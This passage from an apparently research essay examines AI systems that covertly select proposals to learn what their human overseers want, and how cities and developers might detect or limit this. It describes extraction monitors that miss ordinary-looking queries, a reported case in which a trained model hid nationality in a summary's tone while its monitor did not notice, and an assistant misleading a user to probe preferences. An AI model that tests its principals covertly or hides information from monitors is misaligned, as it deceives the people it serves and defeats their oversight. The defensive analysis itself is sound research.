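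*Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar experiment on Twitter. For three to eight weeks, some accounts added connections only from the platform's suggestions, while others ignored the suggestions. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), summarizing the experiment, reports that the accounts that ignored the suggestions ended up with more homogeneous networks. It also describes an audit by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara with 120 accounts on X during the 2024 US presidential election, in which right-leaning accounts benefited most from exposure outside their own networks.

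These audits can show that a platform's output depends on what an account does. They were not designed to detect whether the platform chose an item in order to learn from the response, and it is hard to see how they could. For example, Meta built a system called PIE to explore users' interests. A controlled account that passed over three videos by an unfamiliar creator would probably see fewer from that creator afterwards, but the same would happen with a recommender that never explored. Outsiders know that PIE was meant to reduce uncertainty because Meta's researchers said so.

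Better tools may make the audits more precise. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses AI agents as the simulated users and varies their attributes separately from their behaviour. An auditor of a solver could give two simulated planners different professions and have them make identical decisions. Any difference in what they see would then come from the solver's assumptions about those professions. The audits also face legal obstacles. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) points out that such tests can require researchers to misrepresent themselves to the platform.

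### Monitors that look for information-gathering

Companies that sell access to AI models have a similar problem, since some customers send queries to copy the model. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) showed that such copying is very close to active learning with synthesis, because the customer can construct any query. At Amazon's prices, about nine cents' worth of queries was enough to copy most simple linear classifiers. The customer corresponds to the solver, and the company's model to the planner.

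Monitors for this kind of copying examine the stream of incoming queries. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these monitors. They generally flagged generated queries with a distinctive style but largely missed queries that looked like ordinary use. A monitor has only the queries to go on, so it can detect a customer's intent only if that intent makes the queries look unusual. The test was small, with only four batches of ordinary queries for measuring false alarms.

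This is discouraging for anyone who wants to monitor a solver, because its candidates are supposed to look like ordinary solutions. A network for $513 million looks like any other proposal, even though the decision to accept or discard it halves the list of possible ceilings. The monitors also judged queries in batches of 50, while a halving search over 1,024 goals needs only 10 queries.

Because the log records the planner's decisions, an auditor of the solver can calculate how evenly each candidate divided the goals that were still possible at that point. A long run of nearly even splits would be hard to explain as chance. But the auditor has to guess which goals the solver considered possible, and a seller looking for the highest price a buyer will pay may produce the same run.

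### Looking for a model of the user inside the solver

Since behaviour may not reveal a purpose, an auditor with access to the solver could examine its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from the activations. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of the chatbot LLaMa2Chat-13B. Their dashboard showed users the model's estimates of these attributes and let users change them.

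A probe can score well even if the model has worked out nothing about the user. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each score with a floor, which is how well a simple method predicts the same thing from the input text alone, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. The useful quantity is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For example, some probes that learned to recognize true statements about the sizes of numbers also recognized correct Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy. A text-only method scored 49% on the same task, so the probes achieved 94% of the possible improvement from 49% to 100%. The user-attribute probes did much worse by this standard. Their accuracy was 94% to 98%, but a classifier that only counted short sequences in the conversation reached 92% to 98%. The people in these conversations were role-played, and the text was written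 to reveal their attributes. Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

The same problem would arise with the planner. After a completed binary search, the most expensive network the planner accepted costs exactly as much as the ceiling, unless the ceiling is the lowest one possible. Anyone can read that number from the log, so the floor is almost as high as the ceiling score. Even if a probe predicted the planner's limit perfectly, we would learn almost nothing about the solver.

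Changing the internal representation and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes is more convincing. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, did this with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user in a conversation, covering 13 attributes such as income and education. They then learned to compress the model's activations into 128 numbers. When they inserted those numbers into a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation, the copy gave similar answers about the user.

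Editing the 128 numbers changed the models' answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edits switched 78% of answers to the intended value, compared with 21% for editing the original activations directly and 13% for a random change of the same size. In one example, lowering the user's inferred income made the model recommend cheaper travel. The edits were not very precise, because answers about other attributes also changed 37% of the time.

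This is good evidence that some language models represent their user in a way that affects what they produce. However, Holmov and colleagues chose the attributes in advance, so an auditor using their method would have to know which goals to look for. They also found that probes trained on explicit statements about the user scored at least 0.98 on similar statements but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. An auditor who tested a solver with planners who state their goals could therefore miss how it represents goals it infers from decisions.

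Structure inside a model can also be misleading. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examined a recommender that reads written profiles of its users. The profiles formed clear groups in the model's activations, but the groups reflected the profiles' wording and matched the tastes of 1,500 users no better than chance. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces a model's inferences about its user to individual neurons. Its test cases were contrived, with a user who mentions a fact about themselves and then asks for the summary box of an imaginary Wikipedia article about them.

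Even a clear model of the planner would not show that the solver had selected candidates to build it, because a solver can learn from decisions on candidates it chose for other reasons. An auditor would need to test whether the solver's uncertainty about the planner affects which candidates it shows. Holmov and colleagues edited what a model believed about a user, and an auditor could similarly edit how certain the solver is about the planner's goal. If the solver stopped showing risky networks once it was made certain of the goal, its uncertainty must have been one reason it showed them. That would be much stronger evidence of selection for information than anything in the log, though the solver might still be selecting for information only because it helps get more networks accepted later.

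## Ways to prevent it and what they cost

A city can limit what its solver learns from the planner's decision even if it cannot tell why the solver showed a particular network. The city can restrict which reports the solver receives, which networks it may show, or what it retains. Developers can also train the solver so that it gains nothing by testing the planner. All of these measures make the solver less useful in some way, and several are easy to get around.

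### Reporting less

The simplest measure is to cap the number of decisions the solver sees. Because k decisions carry at most k bits, five decisions can at best narrow 1,024 equally likely rules to 32. The planner can keep reviewing networks after the cap is reached, but the solver can't use the responses to improve them. A cap is much less effective against a solver that already knows about other planners. In the earlier example, 16 common rules had a combined probability of 90%, and five decisions were enough to find any of them.

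The city could also combine many decisions into one report. Suppose the planner reviews n networks in private and reveals only which one they accepted. There are n possible reports, so each carries at most log₂n bits. For ten networks that is 3.3 bits, or 3.5 if the planner can also report that none was acceptable, compared with up to ten bits for ten separate decisions. But information accumulates across reports. If a planner always picks the most expensive network within their ceiling, three such reports can identify one of 1,024 ceilings.

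Some reports could be deliberately false. The planner's decision takes effect as usual, but the reporting software gives the solver the opposite answer with a fixed probability. Statisticians call this randomized response, and it goes back to a 1965 paper by Warner. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) applies it to yes-or-no preferences, flipping each answer with probability

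1/(e^ε + 1),

where ε measures how much privacy each report gives up. Flipping a quarter of the reports corresponds to ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A reported acceptance is then three times as likely if the planner accepted the network as if they discarded it. To the solver, the flips look like a planner who makes random errors 25% of the time. Each report therefore carries at most 0.19 bits, and the solver needs at least five times as many decisions.

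Flipping protects a single decision better than it protects the rule behind all of them. Each report can multiply the odds between two rules by up to three, so ten reports can multiply them by up to 59,049. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a similar accumulation in training, where privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of times training uses the same example. The solver may also be able to average out the flips, just as it would average out a planner's random errors. If the software makes a new random choice for every report, the majority of nine reports on one network matches the planner's true decision 95% of the time. Storing one choice per network prevents this, but the solver could still average the reports on nearly identical networks.

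A company that only wants to learn about its users in general loses much less. Suppose 70% of 10,000 planners accept a network and the software flips a quarter of the reports. About 60% of the reports will be acceptances. Because the company knows the flip rate, it can estimate the true figure as 2 × (60% − 25%) = 70%. The standard error is about 1 percentage point, compared with 0.5 without flipping. The method in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* makes a similar correction so that noise doesn't change the average training update. *On the Sample Complexity of Differentially Private Policy Optimization* (2025) finds that privacy often adds only a lower-order term to the number of samples that training needs, so the share of samples needed for privacy shrinks as the data grows.

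Randomized response is cruder for ratings than for accept-or-discard decisions. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) points out that it treats all wrong answers alike, so a rating of 5 is as likely to become a 1 as a 4. An accept-or-discard decision has only one wrong answer. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that much of the recent research protects only the preference label and treats the rest of the exchange as public. This gap is more serious, because flipping a decision does not hide it if the planner explains the discard in a comment that the solver can read.

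### Restricting the choice of candidates

The city could instead report every decision accurately but make the solver commit to its full list, in order, before the first decision. Ten networks fixed in advance can divide 1,024 cost ceilings into at most 11 groups, so the solver learns at most 3.5 bits from them instead of ten. But with ten independent objections, committing in advance doesn't reduce what the solver learns, because it can include all ten tests in the list.

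Drawing candidates at random from a qualified pool may not remove that opportunity if the solver composed the pool. If the pool contains only the ten test networks, the solver learns as much from a random order as from any other. The pool has to come from another source, or be so large and varied that a few random draws are unlikely to form a good test. The planner then sees worse networks on average. If they review ten random networks from a pool of 200, the best of the ten will rank about 18th in the pool on average.

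The table compares these measures over ten decisions. The last column uses the earlier example, in which a planner wants either speed or coverage and has a 70% chance of accepting a safe network. It assumes the solver makes the best use of whatever it is allowed to see.

| Measure | Bits learned about 1,024 ceilings | Bits learned about ten objections | Expected acceptances in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
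| None | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| A quarter of reports flipped | 1.9 | 1.9 | 8.3 |
| Solver's own list, fixed in advance | 3.5 | 10 | 7 |
| Random candidates | 2.9 on average | 6.5 on average | 5.7 |

The planner loses little from flipping here because the solver needs only one bit to tell whether the goal is speed or coverage, and repeated decisions soon provide it. With 1,024 possible goals, the loss would be much larger. In the last row, each draw is equally likely to be the fast, the broad or the safe network, so the planner often sees one they don't want.

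A separate process could also choose what to show, for instance by ranking the solver's networks by predicted ridership. This works only if the solver cannot steer the ranking. A solver that knows the formula can submit one network with high predicted ridership and several with low predicted ridership, which leaves the process no real choice. The process must also not learn from the planner's decisions, or it could start choosing networks for the information those decisions would reveal.

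Restricting the solver to a list of approved networks is less effective than it sounds. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a similar restriction for oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. To reduce the risk of an oracle manipulating its readers, their low-bandwidth oracle may choose only from answers that people consider safe. They warn that safe answers can still be dangerous in combination. In their example, people trust messages of up to five bits but need a ten-bit answer, so they ask two oracles for half each, and the two halves form a harmful message. Queries can combine in the same way. Each of 200 approved networks may be harmless, yet eight decisions on them can reveal which of 201 groups a planner's ceiling falls into.

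### Keeping decisions out of the solver's memory

The city could withhold the planner's decisions from the solver, or reset the solver after each one, but some information can still leak. Suppose the solver can see which networks it has shown but not what the planner decided. If the planner stops at the first network they accept, a request for another means they discarded all the earlier ones. A solver that has shown networks for $513 million and $257 million can then infer from a third request that the ceiling is below $257 million. The city can avoid this by requesting a fixed number of networks at once. Accepted work can also reveal decisions, as when Cursor Tab reads a codebase that contains suggestions the user accepted.

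If the solver doesn't see the planner's decisions, it cannot learn which of its networks the planner liked. In the speed-and-coverage example, its best option is then to show the safe network every time, which the planner is expected to accept seven times out of ten. A planner who finds the networks too expensive has to write a cost limit into the problem statement. If there are 1,024 possible limits, stating the exact one gives the solver as much information as ten perfect decisions would, but the planner knows what they have disclosed.

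Information can also get back to the solver through its developers. Kumar and Garrabrant described how engineers who reject a flawed design and debug the system gradually favour designs that get past them. The amount of information depends on how the engineers respond. If they try eight versions of a solver and keep the one with the most acceptances, their choice carries at most three bits. If they retrain the solver on 10,000 recorded decisions, up to 10,000 bits can enter its weights, even if it forgets everything between sessions. Keeping human information out therefore requires a limit for the whole development process, as well as for each session.

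### Replacing the planner with a written specification

A program could accept or discard networks instead of the planner, by checking whether each network costs no more than $300 million and puts every home within 400 metres of a stop. The solver could query this program a million times and learn only the specification, which the city could have given it at the start. *Thoughts on Human Models* calls for turning useful tasks into well-specified ones that do not depend on people, such as theorem proving. It also warns that explicit specifications usually leave out something people care about.

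Human judgement re-enters when someone writes or revises the specification, or chooses among the networks that pass. Suppose a network passes every check but has elevated track beside a school, and the planner responds by banning elevated track. If the planner was equally likely to object to any of 45 features, the new rule conveys 5.5 bits, whereas simply discarding the network would convey at most one. A solver that selects for information could exploit this by proposing valid networks with different unmentioned features and watching which rules the planner adds. The city could refuse to revise the specification once the solver has started, but it would then have to accept the omissions or start again with a new solver.

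### Removing the reason to test

Besides limiting what a solver can find out, developers can change what it gains from finding out. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained agents only on the reward for the current step, so an agent earned nothing at that step for setting up a later success. To keep the agents from being short-sighted, an overseer can add a reward for how useful each step looks for the future, but has to judge this without seeing what the step leads to.

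One of their experiments had two steps. A language model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not detect this. Like a test candidate, the coded summary was useful only because of a later step, in this case the loan decision. The model trained with MONA did not encode nationality in its summaries, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

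In the speed-and-coverage example, a solver trained this way would show the safe network in every round and expect seven acceptances instead of 9.5. An overseer who thought a test was worthwhile could recover the difference by adding more than 0.2 points for showing the fast network first. The solver would then test the planner, but it would do so because a person had approved of the test. It would also use the planner's answer, since a one-round objective still rewards it for making the best proposal from what it already knows.

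In MONA, the overseer's reward must not depend on how later rounds turn out. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decision that a fixed copy of the model went on to make, the hidden code came back. Krueger and colleagues found that population-based training, which selects among versions of a model, can also restore the incentive. An agent trained with MONA will not learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37, which top players at first took for a blunder. They intended MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they thought too limited to need it.

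Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. With a small probability, software hides the answer and later scores it against what happened. Otherwise the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. It therefore gains nothing by influencing its readers, and it does best by giving the answer that would be right if nobody read it.

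A program might score 1% of the networks produced by a transit solver built like this, with the solver getting no reward from the planner's decisions on the rest. The solver would then have no incentive to seek the information those decisions reveal. But the program needs a specification, which could again omit things that matter, and collecting 1,000 scored examples would take about 100,000 networks. The answers can also be wrong when people read them, because publishing an answer can change the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies in a simulation where published forecasts affected profits. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The neural network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

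*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* restates the design as a form of supervised learning in which the correct answers come from a source the oracle cannot influence. For example, planners could judge existing networks while a solver predicts their decisions. Because the solver would not choose the networks, it could not select them for the information that the planners' decisions would reveal. It would still learn a rule for what the planners accept, so it could still form the model of human approval that worried Kumar and Garrabrant.

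The post also warns that training may produce a system that pursues something other than its reward in the current round. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* similarly argues that counterfactual oracles are safer only to the degree that training makes them ignore the consequences of their predictions, and that this is unlikely to happen by default.

A one-round objective gives a solver no reason to query, but the solver can still see the planner's decisions and work out which network would split the remaining rules. It might do so out of habit from other training or because someone instructs it to. A solver that never sees a decision but is rewarded for a month's acceptances has a strong reason to learn about the planner, and it could come to exploit any leak, such as a request for another network. Developers worried about both problems would need to combine a one-round objective with hidden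 decisions and accept the drawbacks of both.

### Letting the solver ask openly

Even a solver that fully shares the planner's goals may have a reason to test the planner covertly. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant on a computing cluster will later have to choose between a CPU machine and a GPU machine for a user. The user is currently choosing between two CPU machines, so their choice does not reveal which type they prefer. The assistant can find out by making one of the CPU machines look like a GPU machine and seeing which the user picks, which misleads the user but helps the assistant serve them better later.

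The incentive depends on the user simply picking whichever machine looks best. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the user and the assistant can also exchange messages freely, at least one of the pair's best strategies involves no such interference. The user can state the preference, so the assistant does not have to set up a choice to reveal it. In practice, messages take time, and people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other. The solver can still query covertly, but open communication removes one good reason to do so and does not limit what the solver can learn.

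Asking questions openly can also produce better answers. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot direct its preference questions at the parts of a task that a person's earlier instructions had left unclear. In simulations with few questions, this beat a standard active-learning method by up to 30.8%. The standard method also chose its questions, so the figure measures the benefit of better targeting, not everything that would be lost by banning selection. In a user study, the robot also learned more when it explained what each question was about, and explanations and targeting each made the other more effective. Similarly, a solver that labelled a network as a test of the planner's view on elevated track might get a more reliable answer than one that disguised it as a proposal. The planner could then bluff, but could also decline to answer.

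### Whether solvers should learn what people want

Many researchers think AI systems should learn people's goals. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, defended this view against Garrabrant in a conversation that Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Shah argued that a system always needs some information about human preferences to do something people like. Systems with fewer bits about the desired behaviour are therefore less useful. If only one in 1,024 networks suits a planner, a solver needs about ten bits to propose a suitable one reliably. Those bits can come from a specification, knowledge of other planners or decisions, and a city that blocks one source has to rely more on the others.

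Supporters of assistance games go further, proposing that the person and the assistant share a reward that only the person fully knows, as in the Minecraft experiments. Laidlaw and colleagues criticize ordinary training on human ratings because it discourages assistants from asking clarifying questions. In an assistance game, the assistant can raise the shared reward by resolving uncertainty about the goal, but not by fooling the person. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, has since given the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated games of this kind in which the assistant sees only the person's actions.

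This argument is weaker for solvers trained on acceptance. Laidlaw and colleagues could reward progress towards the true house designs because they had them. A company that trains on accept-or-discard decisions sees only what planners approved, so it may also reward bad networks that look good.

An assistant can also be useful without a model of the person's goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains assistants to increase a person's influence over what happens next. A transit solver could do something similar by making networks easy for the planner to alter. But the method still learns which outcomes a person's actions tend to lead to, so it does use some information about people.

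By the time he spoke with Shah, Garrabrant had changed his main reason for avoiding human models. He thought overseers might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but he had little hope that they could tell whether it was modelling people to help them or to manipulate them. A ban on all thinking about people would then be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation alone. Shah was more optimistic about oversight. He also thought that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, and he favoured steering AI towards engineering and away from marketing. He conceded that judging how a system reasons, as well as its results, gives the system more information about people.

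Hiding such information may not work for long. Christiano (2021), in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, considers some leakage inevitable. He compares the approach to "security through obscurity" because safety would depend on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable system. Shah had a similar concern. He thought a system without human models might be safer if it were only somewhat smarter than people, but that a far more capable one could start learning about people, and learn very quickly.

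Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely forever on systems without human models. He was unsure which approach was riskier and wanted researchers to study both, partly because so few were working on systems without human models. Shah still would not have put resources into them, and he estimated that a plan based on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work.
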